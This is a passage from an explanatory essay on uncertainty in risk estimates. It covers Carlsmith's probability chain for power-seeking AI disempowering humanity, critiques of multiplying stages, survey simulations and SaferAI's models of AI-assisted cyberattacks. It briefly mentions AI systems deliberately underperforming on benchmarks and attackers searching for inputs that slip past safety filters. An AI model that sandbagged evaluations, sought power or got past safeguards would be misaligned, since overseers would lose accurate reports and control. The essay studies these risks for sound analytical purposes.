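| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
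| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

An existential catastrophe, roughly, is an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures open to human civilisation.

The two 40% figures lower the total most. Carlsmith expects it to be very hard to build a system that would not seek power under any circumstances. He is much less sure how hard it is to build one that behaves well in the circumstances it will actually meet, and he expects ordinary testing to expose many problems before deployment. On the fifth premise, he points out that $1 trillion in damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far less severe than humans losing control.

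He called the numbers unstable. With low and high values for every premise, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Sampling the premises from distributions gave a narrower range, as it did in the risk example, but he noted that this missed some correlations. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but his note on the change gives no new figures for the premises.

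### The multiple-stage objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of catastrophe from AI, thinks that multiplying probabilities through a list of stages tends to give answers that are far too low. His main example in *the multiple stage fallacy* is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination and put his chances at 2%. According to the wiki article *multiple stage fallacy*, Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each stage. By late March Trump had passed four stages, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination, whereas two remaining stages at 50% each would have implied 25%.

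The objection has three parts. First, people don't fully imagine how they would revise their views if the earlier stages had come true. If a candidate has survived four stages, that is evidence about the voters, and it should make the fifth stage look easier. Second, people avoid assigning probabilities near 100%, so each added stage lowers the total even if it was almost certain to happen. Third, the outcome may not require every stage listed. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) makes the general claim that multiplying stage probabilities gives answers that are systematically too low, though its author is only about 75% confident of the essay's claims.

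Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, applied this kind of criticism to Carlsmith. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he agrees that the risk is at least 5% but considers that number "much too low". Elsewhere he has suggested assuming instead that catastrophe is the default and that several things must go right to prevent it. If six things must go right and each has an 80% chance, humanity avoids catastrophe only 26% of the time. Under this assumption, the same reluctance to write 95% instead of 80% makes the risk look too high. Carlsmith did restate his argument in terms of things going well, but he gave each premise's chance of being false. Catastrophe still required all six premises to be true, so the result was the same 5%.

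One reply is that the multiplication is correct, because each probability is conditional on the earlier stages. If the answer is wrong, at least one input is wrong or the list of stages leaves something out, and a critic should be able to say which. Carlsmith anticipated all three complaints and answered along similar lines. He says some outcomes require many conditions, and forecasting the conclusion in one step can hide them. He also says a bias in one method doesn't show that another method is better. As a partial check, he cut the argument down to three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He didn't think this proved much, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

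Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics works, meaning that people frozen after death can later be revived. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman denies having listed extra stages to get a low answer. He wanted cryonics to work, and before building his model he set a probability above which he would sign up. He also thinks such models help people avoid the planning fallacy, the habit of expecting a project to go smoothly because they haven't thought through the steps. Neither example settles whether multiplying stages does worse than a direct guess, because Yudkowsky chose both to illustrate failure and nobody yet knows whether cryonics works.

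### How far the objection moves the estimate

We can test the objection on Carlsmith's numbers by making each supposed mistake and seeing how much the total changes.

| Change to Carlsmith's estimate | Total |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| First five premises 5 percentage points higher | 8% |
| First five premises 10 percentage points higher | 12% |
| Fifth premise 60% instead of 40% | 7.7% |
| A second route to catastrophe | 9% |
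| First five premises 5 points higher, and a second route | 13% |

The 60% in the fourth row represents the view of someone who thinks a trillion dollars of damage would be stronger evidence about the world's ability to stop such systems than Carlsmith assumed.

On the second route, the third premise fails because safe systems turn out not to be much harder to build, but a careless developer deploys an unsafe one anyway. The probability that the first two premises hold and the third fails is 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 31%. In Carlsmith's main scenario, the last three premises together have a probability of 25%. If they are half as likely on the second route, it adds 3.9 percentage points. We can add the two routes' probabilities because both routes can't happen. Carlsmith accepts that such routes exist and that his total is therefore a lower bound, but he would add only a percentage point or two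 for them.

Small, plausible corrections therefore more than double the estimate, which is about as far as Carlsmith himself later moved, but they don't raise it to 50% or more. Six factors that multiply to 50% have a geometric mean of about 89%, while Carlsmith's have a geometric mean of 61%. A general bias in how people multiply probabilities isn't enough to explain that gap, so someone who puts the risk at 50% or more must disagree with him about AI, particularly about how hard it is to build safe systems and to stop unsafe ones.

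### An empty galaxy with a large mean

When a risk is uncertain, one also has to decide which summary of it to report. An example from astronomy is the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that our galaxy has so many stars that it ought to contain other civilisations, yet we see none. Discussions of the paradox usually start with the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy, N, by multiplying seven factors, such as the rate of star formation and the fraction of suitable planets on which life begins.

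Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the paradox comes from using a single best guess for each factor in an estimate of the number of civilisations. In their toy model, the chance of a civilisation at each star is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each factor is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion, and a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have 100 civilisations. If that product were known to be right, the chance of an empty galaxy would be about 4 in 10⁴⁴. When Sandberg and colleagues instead drew the nine factors at random, 21% of the galaxies were empty.

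The mean number of civilisations is 100 in both calculations, because the mean of a product of independent factors is the product of their means. Only the spread has changed. A few draws in which all the factors are high produce thousands of civilisations and hold up the mean, while the median is only about 9. The chance that the galaxy is empty is

chance of empty galaxy = mean of e^(−N), over all the draws of N

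which is very different from putting the mean of N into the same formula. Once N is well above zero, raising it further hardly lowers the chance of an empty galaxy, so the draws with thousands of civilisations can't make up for those with almost none.

They then used the real equation in two ways. First they collected published estimates of each factor, then many times over picked one at random for every factor and multiplied the picks together. Second, they replaced the published estimates with their own distributions.

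| Source of the factors | Mean N | Median N | Chance that N is below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published estimates, recombined | 53 million | 100 | 30% |
| Their own distributions | 27 million | 0.32 | 52% |

Here N is the average number of civilizations a galaxy like ours would have, given one set of values for the factors. Sandberg and colleagues treat the chance that N is below 1 as the chance that we are alone, which they found to be a close approximation.

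Their own result depends mainly on how uncertain they are about the origin of life. They give its rate a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. Even with every other factor at its most optimistic published value, N is below 1 in 41% of cases. Someone who thinks chemists know much more than this about how life begins would get a smaller figure. But even with much narrower distributions, a large mean can go with a substantial chance of an empty galaxy. In the toy model, the mean is 100 civilisations and the chance of an empty galaxy is 21%.

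### Froolow's simulation

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), the health economist Froolow applied this method to Carlsmith's structure. He wrote the essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropy. The fund put the risk from out-of-control AI at 15% and had said that an estimate below 3% would greatly change its plans.

Forty-two readers of websites where people discuss AI risk answered his survey, and 14 of them described themselves as at least marginally expert. The questions assumed that advanced AI had been invented and set no deadline for the catastrophe. One added step excluded cases in which people deliberately order an AI system to cause a catastrophe. As in Carlsmith's estimate, each answer was conditional on the earlier steps.

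| Step | All respondents | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use the systems | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Safe systems much harder to build at first | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives them a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| They receive inputs that let them do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| They disempower roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
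| Product of the steps | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Direct answer to the overall question | 23.2% | 39.1% |

In the last two rows, both groups gave higher figures when asked directly, as the multiple-stage objection predicts, but only by a factor of about 1.2 to 1.3. However, the same people answered both kinds of question in one sitting and may have tried to make their answers agree.

The averages in the table are geometric means of odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). Each average comes from averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting the result back into a probability. For risks of 1% and 49%, this gives about 9%, while the arithmetic mean is 25%. Odds of zero have no logarithm, so Froolow changed answers of 0% to 1% and answers of 100% to 99%.

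Froolow then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one picked a respondent's answer at random, separately for each of the six steps, and multiplied the six answers. The geometric mean of the results was 1.6%. A little over half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, and about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. He concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

The simulated risks spread so far downwards because a high answer at one step can't make up for a low answer at another. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and the product is still 1.3% even if the sixth step is certain. With six steps, there is a good chance of drawing at least one very low answer.

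A few respondents can therefore have a large effect on the geometric mean. When Froolow dropped the highest and lowest 10% of answers for each step, the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%, well above the Future Fund's threshold of 3%.

### Which average to act on

Several readers objected that 1.6% isn't the probability of a catastrophe. Humanity will live in only one of the simulated worlds and doesn't know which, so the probability of catastrophe is the arithmetic mean of the risks in those worlds, just as 0.25 was the right figure for a step whose chance of success was either 0.1 or 0.4. In Froolow's simulation, this mean was about 9.7%. Readers also pointed out that 7.6% of the simulated worlds had a risk above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or about 2.7 percentage points, so the overall probability can't be 1.6%.

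Suppose a risk is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, and a bet pays $80 if the event happens and loses $20 if it doesn't. The overall probability of the event is 25%, so the bet gains $5 on average. Someone who used the geometric mean of the odds, which gives a probability of 9%, would expect to lose $11 and would turn the bet down. Someone who used the same method to decide how much to insure against rare disasters would buy too little insurance.

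This objection is correct, and it shows why the method from astronomy doesn't carry over. The chance of an empty galaxy isn't proportional to N, so spreading out N changes that chance even if the mean of N stays the same. In Carlsmith's structure, the output is already the probability of the event. If the steps are independent, its mean is the product of the steps' mean probabilities, however widely those probabilities vary. When a reader asked for that product, Froolow calculated 9.74%, almost exactly what the simulation gave. The drop from 18.7% to 1.6% therefore comes from the choice of averages, because adding the uncertainty doesn't change the result when arithmetic means are used throughout.

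The arithmetic mean also has a weakness here, because the simulation mixes answers from different people. Suppose one respondent gives 20% for each of the six steps and another gives 90%. Multiplying each person's answers gives totals of 0.006% and 53%, with a mean of 27%. If their answers are mixed at random, each step averages 55% and the mean total is only 2.8%. Mixing treats a general difference in outlook as six unrelated disagreements. This removes the positive correlation between each person's answers, which lowers the mean of the product. In the survey, the respondents' own products had a mean of about 17%, compared with 9.7% after mixing.

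Froolow considered the correlations between answers too weak to overturn his conclusion, and the geometric mean did change less, from 2.3% to 1.6%. But for someone who wants to know the probability, the difference is nearly a factor of two. Keeping each person's answers together seems better, unless there is reason to think the pattern in them comes only from errors of reasoning.

The geometric mean of odds is properly used to pool several forecasters' considered opinions about one event. Its supporters cite comparisons in which it predicted outcomes better than the arithmetic mean of the forecasts. But the 5,000 products aren't forecasts that anyone made. One reader suggested using the geometric mean of odds to pool the raw answers to each question, building a distribution for every step, and then taking the arithmetic mean of the total before deciding anything. Froolow replied that he only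 weakly preferred the geometric mean and cared more about the distribution than about any single number.

The distribution, unlike the mean alone, can show a funder that research could be very valuable. With a median below 3% and a mean near 10%, research might reveal that the risk is far lower or far higher than the current estimate. A household that faces a 10% yearly chance of an electrical fire might buy expensive insurance. But if the true risk is either 1% or 50%, depending on which electrician wired the house, it should first find out who did the work. Froolow found that the fifth step, whether humanity could stop such systems, separated low-risk worlds from high-risk ones better than any other step that concerned out-of-control AI, and he recommended more research on it.

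That recommendation depends on what the spread represents. Research could reduce lack of knowledge but not chance, and the survey doesn't separate the two because each respondent gave only one number per question. The simulated worlds show how much the respondents disagree, which is only a rough guide to how much they might learn. For the same reason, "most worlds are low-risk" describes these respondents' answers, and it doesn't justify ignoring the minority of worlds that account for most of the 9.7%.

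### Adding time to the model

In a follow-up essay, Froolow changed the model's structure to account for when events happen, which a plain product of probabilities ignores. In the new model, AI systems may cause a catastrophe, researchers may find a way to make such systems safe, or another disaster, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic, may occur. Whichever happens first prevents the others.

When he kept the probability of each step fixed at its mean and drew only the dates at random from his survey, the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%. The median respondent expected a catastrophe, if there was one, between 2054 and 2057, and a solution to the safety problem in 2060. A model that used only these medians would always put the solution a few years too late, whereas one that uses the full spread of dates sometimes puts it before the catastrophe. Moving the invention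 of advanced AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk.

Part of the fall occurs because another disaster happens first in some runs, which is no comfort. The rest depends on the generous assumption that a single discovery removes the danger completely, and Froolow admits that progress on safety may not come in one step. The simulation also draws each date separately, so it can pair one respondent's late catastrophe date with another's early solution date. Only about 20% of respondents put the solution first, so the simulation may put it first too often. The result is more convincing as evidence that timing matters than as a new estimate of the risk.

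It also leaves open the largest structural question, which is whether to model catastrophe as a series of steps that must all go wrong. Froolow searched for published models that gave a probability to every step and found eleven, but ten were reviews that put new numbers into Carlsmith's premises. He tried merging some of the steps, which barely changed the geometric mean, but catastrophe still required every remaining step to go wrong. Critics argued that the low figures followed largely from that requirement. If the same survey method asked what must go right for humanity to survive, every pessimistic answer would lower the chance of survival, and the simulation would be full of high-risk worlds.

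Froolow agreed that the structure needed separate study and described his second essay as an example of how much it can matter. Giving weight to a rival structure, as some timeline forecasters do, could matter more. If a forecaster gives 80% weight to the model with a mean of 9.7% and 20% to one in which catastrophe is the default, with a probability of 60%, the combined risk is about 20%. That increase of 10 percentage points is more than three times the reduction Froolow got by adding time.

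## Risk models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Cyberattacks happen every day, so an estimate of the harm they cause can start from past incidents, unlike an estimate of AI catastrophe. SaferAI, a research organisation, used this advantage in two papers of December 2025, which together are the fullest published example of propagating uncertainty through a model of AI misuse. Murray and colleagues set out the method in one of them. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, then applied it to nine kinds of attack. For each kind, they calculate

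expected annual harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

in US dollars. The probability of success is itself a product of up to 14 steps, taken from a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics. The chain is therefore like the risk example with three more factors.

Each scenario combines a type of attacker, from hobbyists to the most capable states, with a type of target and a type of attack. Of the hundreds of possible combinations, the team kept nine that were realistic and seemed likely to change with AI, most of which had precedents.

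The team calculated the harm at three levels of AI capability. The baseline assumes that AI gives attackers no real help, and its inputs come mostly from incident reports, government agencies and security companies. The other two levels depend on two benchmarks, each with 40 tasks: Cybench, which uses security competition puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. The "state of the art" level represents AI in October 2025, when the best results the team used were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. At the "saturated" level, AI can reliably do every task in both benchmarks.

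One expert reviewed each baseline model. To test whether such reviews catch mistakes, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one model, along with the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three, but he knew that some values might be false, and the changes were large. They had lowered one probability from 90% to 25%. They had raised another from 50% to 85%, and he suggested 60% instead. The review therefore seems able to catch large errors, but not to determine exact values.

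### What the experts estimated

Nobody has measured how much a given benchmark score changes an attacker's chances, so the team asked cybersecurity experts. It approached 43, and the nine who agreed to take part worked on a single scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company.

For each input, the experts imagined an AI system that could reliably do a particular benchmark task but nothing harder. They gave a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lay between the two bounds. With ten inputs and five tasks, each expert gave 50 sets of answers, then answered again after a group discussion. To save effort, the team skipped steps whose baseline probability was at least 85%. Skipping any one of these steps can't matter much, since raising its probability from 85% to 100% would multiply the result by only 1.18.

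Asking experts for a confidence level tells the analyst whether a range is meant as, for example, a 60% or a 90% range, but it doesn't make the range accurate. Experts who disagree with everyone else have reason to be less sure, so the team checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts were hardly less confident when their guesses were outliers. This check tests consistency rather than accuracy, because all nine experts could be wrong in the same direction.

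For the other eight scenarios, the team used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five experts with different backgrounds. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

### From ranges to a distribution

The team fitted a beta distribution to each probability. A beta distribution covers only values between 0 and 1, so it avoids the impossible draws that a lognormal distribution sometimes produces. For the numbers of attackers and attempts and the damage, they used a PERT distribution, which is a beta distribution stretched between a lowest and a highest value, with

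mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

They treated each expert's best guess as the most likely value, which is below the mean when the distribution has a long upper tail. For example, if the most likely damage is $1 million and the fitted limits are $0.2 million and $7.8 million, the mean is $2 million. In the risk example, a beta distribution that peaks at 0.2 and has a 90% range of roughly 0.1 to 0.4 has a mean of about 0.23. Multiplying five such means gives about 0.00064, twice the product of the best guesses.

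In outline, the simulation for one scenario and one capability level is:

```
repeat many times:
    pick one expert, all equally likely
    draw attackers, attempts and damage from that expert's distributions
    draw each step's probability from that expert's distributions
    success = product of the step probabilities
    save attackers * attempts * success * damage
```

Each run gives the expected harm for one set of inputs, so the spread of the results represents only lack of knowledge. Murray and colleagues considered adding an inner loop for chance but left it out to keep the model simple. Their results can therefore support a claim such as "we are 90% confident that expected annual harm exceeds $1 billion", but not the same claim about the harm in a particular year.

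For rare, costly attacks, the harm in a given year can differ greatly from the expected annual harm. Suppose an attack succeeds once every two years on average and costs $1 billion each time. Expected annual harm is $500 million, but if the attacks are independent, about 61% of years have no successful attack and 9% have two or more.

### How the model handles correlation

The model accounts for correlation in three ways. First, the experts estimate each step's chance of success assuming the previous step succeeded. The product of these estimates is correct if nobody can complete a step without completing all the earlier ones. Otherwise it can be wrong, and the team notes that attackers don't always follow the catalogue's order.

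Suppose half of all attackers are skilled. Skilled attackers always succeed at the first and third steps, the others always fail at both, and everyone has a 50% chance of succeeding at the second. The true chance of completing all three steps is 25%. But success at the second step is unrelated to skill, so conditioning each step only on the previous one gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. Experts who picture an attack in progress will probably take all the earlier successes into account, so the error may be small in practice.

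Second, the inputs depend on the AI system's benchmark scores. A more capable system can raise the number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage together. But in the published results, the scores are fixed at each capability level, so they shift the whole distribution from one level to the next without widening it within a level.

Third, every run takes all its inputs from the same expert. Here is an invented example with two experts who give single values.

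| Input | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 50 | 200 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 4 | 16 |
| Probability of success | 1% | 4% |
| Damage per success | $0.5 million | $2 million |
| Expected annual harm | $1 million | $256 million |

If each run picks one expert, half the runs give $1 million and half give $256 million. If each run instead picks an expert separately for every input, the results are as follows.

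| Expected annual harm | One expert per run | Experts mixed input by input |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 50% | 6% |
| $4 million | 0% | 25% |
| $16 million | 0% | 38% |
| $64 million | 0% | 25% |
| $256 million | 50% | 6% |

Mixing narrows the 80% range from $1–256 million to $4–64 million and lowers the mean from $128.5 million to $39 million. The most common result becomes $16 million, which neither expert believes. Froolow's survey of catastrophe estimates had the same problem when he mixed the respondents' answers.

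Mixing can also make the range too wide. If one expert expects many attackers who each do little damage and the other expects a few who each do a lot, they may agree on the total, but mixing their answers would produce some totals that are much higher and others that are much lower. Sampling one expert at a time is right in both cases because it keeps each expert's answers together.

The simulation doesn't capture correlated errors within one expert's answers, because it draws each input separately from that expert's distributions. Positive correlations between the steps would widen the range, as they did in the risk example. Jackson, Raman and colleagues, including Murray, write in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on a workshop with 22 experts, that most current risk models assume independent inputs and that this is rarely justified.

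A shared variable for attackers' skill would be one solution. Murray and colleagues recommend this approach when the common cause is known, and copulas when it isn't, but they used neither for the links between steps in their cyber models.

### Human and simulated experts

Only the ransomware scenario has both human and simulated estimates. For probabilities, the simulated experts' estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average and never differed by more than 15%. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower. If all three quantities were 70% too low, their product would be 0.3³, or 2.7%, of the correct value, making it 37 times too low. In the full model, the largest difference between the human and simulated estimates of how much AI increases total risk was more than a factor of ten.

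The wording of a question can cause part of such a gap. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, repeated the ransomware study with two other language models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, and again found close agreement on probabilities and less on the numbers of attackers and attempts. (Fritz also co-wrote the SaferAI study.) The simulated estimates of ransom payments were also too low. The instructions had listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. The question was about the payment alone, but most simulated experts started from the product of the two figures, $165,000. With clearer wording, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median.

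That product is 70% below $550,000, the same as the largest gap in the original study. The match could be a coincidence, since the original study used a different language model, but it makes a misread question a plausible explanation for some of the difference. The human figures are also an uncertain benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz cite an earlier study in which two panels of human experts answering the same questions differed by 16.6 percentage points on average.

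The simulated experts also agree with each other too much. In the first round of the repeated study, changing the expert's persona shifted the estimates by 2.4 percentage points on average, while changing the language model shifted them by 4.8. Five personas on one model are therefore a poor substitute for five independent people. Sampling one persona at a time preserves their disagreements, but these are small, so the ranges for the eight scenarios without human estimates are probably too narrow.

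The human estimates for ransomware have a long upper tail, with a mean above the 75th percentile. If the distribution were lognormal, its 90% range would extend at least a factor of 9 above and below the median. The error bars in the published charts cover only the middle 50%, so a reader who takes them for 90% ranges will greatly underestimate the uncertainty.

### Results for the nine scenarios

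AI at the level of October 2025 raised expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for phishing by amateurs. AI at the saturated level raised it further. The increase didn't clearly depend on how capable the attackers already were.

In the other two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, the model estimated less harm with AI than without it. The simulated experts argued that current tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than those in the baseline, which lowers the mean.

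In the earlier example, the baseline damage had a most likely value of $1 million and a mean of $2 million. Suppose a simulated expert estimates that AI raises the most likely damage to $1.2 million, with limits of $0.6 million and $1.8 million. The PERT formula then gives a mean of $1.2 million, so the model's estimate of mean damage falls by 40% even though the expert predicted a rise. A better method would be to ask the expert by what factor AI changes the damage and apply that factor to the whole baseline distribution.

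The team also used Shapley values on a logarithmic scale to divide the change in harm among the four factors. On this scale, if the number of attackers doubles and damage quadruples, damage accounts for two thirds of the change. No single factor was the largest contributor in every scenario, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest.

Delta indices, which measure how much fixing one input changes the output's distribution, similarly showed that all four factors contributed to the uncertainty and none dominated. A single study of, say, attackers' success rates would therefore leave most of the uncertainty in place.

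### What the model leaves out

One omission is the link between the number of attackers and their chance of success. Murray and colleagues point out that easier attacks should attract more people. Suppose the number of attackers is equally likely to be 50 or 150, each makes one attempt, and the chance of success is equally likely to be 1% or 3%. The expected number of successes is 2 if the two quantities are independent, but 2.5 if the higher values always occur together.

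The tails of the damage distributions are also too thin. The experts gave ranges for average damage, which is hard to judge when a few disasters account for most of the damage. If 99 attacks in 100 cost $1 million and one costs $1 billion, the average is about $11 million, but someone thinking of a typical attack would say $1 million. A PERT distribution also has a fixed maximum, so the simulation can never draw a higher value. Both papers recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

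A third problem is that benchmark scores can understate what an AI system can do, either because the testers didn't try hard enough to bring out its abilities or because the system deliberately underperformed. Every estimate that depends on the scores would then be too low, in all the scenarios at once. Murray and colleagues expect that the probability of this error, if added to the model, would matter more than any other input.

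Suppose each of the nine scenarios has an expected annual harm of $100 million if the scores are right and $500 million if they are too low, and there is a 20% chance that they are too low.

| | One shared error | Separate error for each scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Mean total | $1.62 billion | $1.62 billion |
| Standard deviation | $1.44 billion | $0.48 billion |
| Chance that the total is $4.5 billion | 20% | 1 in 2 million |

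Only the first column is realistic, because all nine estimates are based on the same AI system and the same tests. Adding more scenarios wouldn't average out the error.

Other omissions make the estimates too high. The model assumes that attackers have full use of the AI system despite its safeguards, and that defenders don't improve their methods in response. Once safeguards become harder to evade, the team suggests multiplying the estimates by the probability that an attacker gets past them.

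The capability levels also need updating, because the "state of the art" results describe AI systems from October 2025 and later systems are more capable. Anyone with newer benchmark scores can enter them, but only up to the saturated level. Beyond that, improvements in AI don't affect the model until experts make new estimates for harder tasks. Lorenz and Fritz argue that simulated experts make such updates cheap. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) discusses using the method for biological risks, where there is no comparable record of past attacks and estimates would depend even more on expert judgement.

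### Orders of magnitude instead of distributions

A less precise alternative is to place each risk in a broad band. Murray and colleagues describe a 2025 proposal by Wisakanto and colleagues that does this for AI. Assessors choose a likelihood band and a severity level, and a matrix combines the two into one of ten risk levels. The bands span orders of magnitude. The suggested formula for likelihood has only three factors: the probability that a capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows.

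Assessors who estimate factors as bands still need to propagate the uncertainty. If each of the three factors has a band that spans a factor of 10, interval propagation gives a product that spans a factor of 1,000. If the factors are independent and log-uniform within their bands, the 90% range of the product spans a factor of about 46. An assessor who puts the product in a single band that spans a factor of 10 therefore overstates its precision.

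Bands avoid suggesting precision that nobody has. They also require far fewer answers, so assessors can cover more kinds of harm. Jackson and colleagues describe the method as a systematic search for hazards that documents its assumptions and uncertainties. But a band can hide a real change. If AI doubles an attacker's chance of success, the scenario may stay in the same band, or move up a level only because it was already near the top of its band.

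Human and simulated experts disagree about the total increase in ransomware risk, sometimes by more than a factor of ten, so a band is about as precise as the evidence allows. Bands would be too coarse for comparing the steps of an attack, since a rise from 20% to 40% in one step's probability could be the most important change in the model. Murray and colleagues at SaferAI similarly recommend against using their exact figures for decisions, but think the models can help to compare risks and decide which defences to strengthen first.

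## When worst-case bounds are appropriate

A worst-case bound doesn't require judging which input values are more likely, so it is easy to compute and hard to dispute. However, it can be far above any value anyone expects. Whether to report one depends on where the input limits come from and what the reader has to decide.

### Inputs with hard limits

Some limits follow from logic or from how someone has set up a system. A probability can't exceed 1. An AI agent whose only means of payment is a prepaid account with $10,000 in it can't spend more than $10,000. If a company runs 50 such agents, it knows without needing a distribution that they can spend at most $500,000, even if they all make the same mistake on the same day.

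An expert's highest plausible value is much less firm than a hard limit. *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis* (Shlyakhter, 1994) measures experts' overconfidence in their uncertainty ranges, using past physical measurements, population forecasts and US energy forecasts. It models the large errors with an exponential distribution, which makes them far more common than a normal distribution would. In the risk example, 0.4 is a hard limit on a step only if something prevents a higher success rate. If it is an expert's judgement, the product of 0.01024 is a high estimate, not a worst-case bound.

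Some chains have no useful worst-case bound. In the timeline example, the doubling time has no hard upper limit, because progress could stall. The latest possible date is then "never", which is correct but is no help in planning.

### Harm that can't be undone

Suppose a developer can release an AI system now or spend $10 million on further tests that would catch any serious flaw. If a flaw would cause $100 million of damage before the developer withdrew the system, the tests are worth their cost when the chance of a flaw is above 10%. If the damage would be permanent and amount to $1 billion, that threshold falls to 1%.

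When harm is irreversible, the developer has to rule out smaller probabilities, but that alone doesn't require worst-case reasoning. A developer with a defensible probability can still compare expected losses. A bound helps when people can't agree on the probability. If the developer can show that it is at most 0.5%, they don't have to settle whether the best estimate is 0.1% or 0.01%. Irreversible harm also prevents the developer from correcting a bad estimate in the usual way, by watching a few failures and revising it.

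*Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) quotes a version of the precautionary principle under which a scientifically plausible mechanism for catastrophe is enough reason to phase out an activity or restrict it significantly. People usually apply the principle where they can't assign probabilities. But a test that requires only a plausible mechanism treats a risk of 1 in 10 and a risk of 1 in a billion alike, when even a crude upper bound can distinguish them.

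### Unknown correlations and attackers

When any one of a few rare failures would cause harm, allowing for any correlation between them barely raises the estimated chance of harm. For the five safeguards, however, it raises the estimated chance that all of them fail from 0.00001 to 0.1. Whether to accept such a high figure depends on whether anything could make the safeguards fail together.

Worst-case bounds are appropriate when an attacker can search for inputs that make a system fail. Suppose three filters each miss 10% of harmful requests, independently, so that 1 request in 1,000 gets past all three. An attacker who tries 1,000 different requests has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then reuse it, with all three filters failing every time. The 1-in-1,000 failure rate is accurate for randomly chosen requests, but not for requests chosen by an attacker who already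 knows which one works.

The worst case is more realistic for deliberate misuse than for accidents, because an attacker may look for the combination of circumstances that defeats every safeguard. For accidents, a simulation with several plausible correlations will usually be more informative than the bound.

### Cheap bounds first

A bound is also enough when it falls below the level that would change the decision. Tiered assessment is based on this idea. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) staff paper *Examination of EPA Risk Assessment Principles and Practices* describes how analysts start with a cautious estimate that takes little data and refine it only if the decision requires more.

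If the intervals in the risk example are hard limits and a regulator will accept a chance of success of up to 0.02 per attempt, the worst-case bound of 0.01024 is enough to show that the risk is acceptable. To dispute this, a critic would have to show that one of the limits is wrong or that the chain leaves out a route to the harm.

If the regulator's limit is 0.005, the bound exceeds it, but that isn't evidence that the risk does. The next easiest option is to tighten one input. If a change to the network caps the chance of the third step at 0.15, the bound falls to 0.4⁴ × 0.15 = 0.0038, which is below the limit, so the analyst can stop.

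The analyst needs distributions only if no input can be tightened. The result then depends on whether the regulator's limit applies to the mean or the 95th percentile. With the lognormal inputs used earlier, the mean of the product is at most 0.0029 under any correlation, so the attack meets a limit of 0.005 on the mean. If the limit applies to the 95th percentile, the attack meets it when the inputs are independent but not when they are perfectly correlated, so the analyst has to defend an assumption about correlation.

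Working through the tiers in this order is safe only if the early tiers are more cautious than the later ones. A screening calculation that omits a route to harm is worse than no screening, because analysts stop investigating once a risk passes.

The engineer Elisabeth Paté-Cornell sorted treatments of uncertainty into six levels in her 1996 paper *Uncertainties in Risk Analysis*. The table applies them to the risk example.

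| Level | What the analyst reports | In the risk example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Whether the hazard exists | An attacker could complete all five steps |
| 1 | The worst loss, without a probability | The full damage from a successful attack |
| 2 | A plausible upper bound | At most 0.01024 per attempt |
| 3 | A best estimate | 0.00032 per attempt |
| 4 | A probability that merges chance and lack of knowledge | 33% for at least one success in 1,000 attempts |
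| 5 | A range that keeps the two apart | 7% to 78% for the same event, with a median of 27% |

A higher level isn't always better. If the full damage at level 1 is small, the analyst can stop there. If removing the hazard costs almost nothing, level 0 is enough. Level 5 is worth the effort when the decision is close and the analyst might be able to learn more about the inputs.

### How caution compounds

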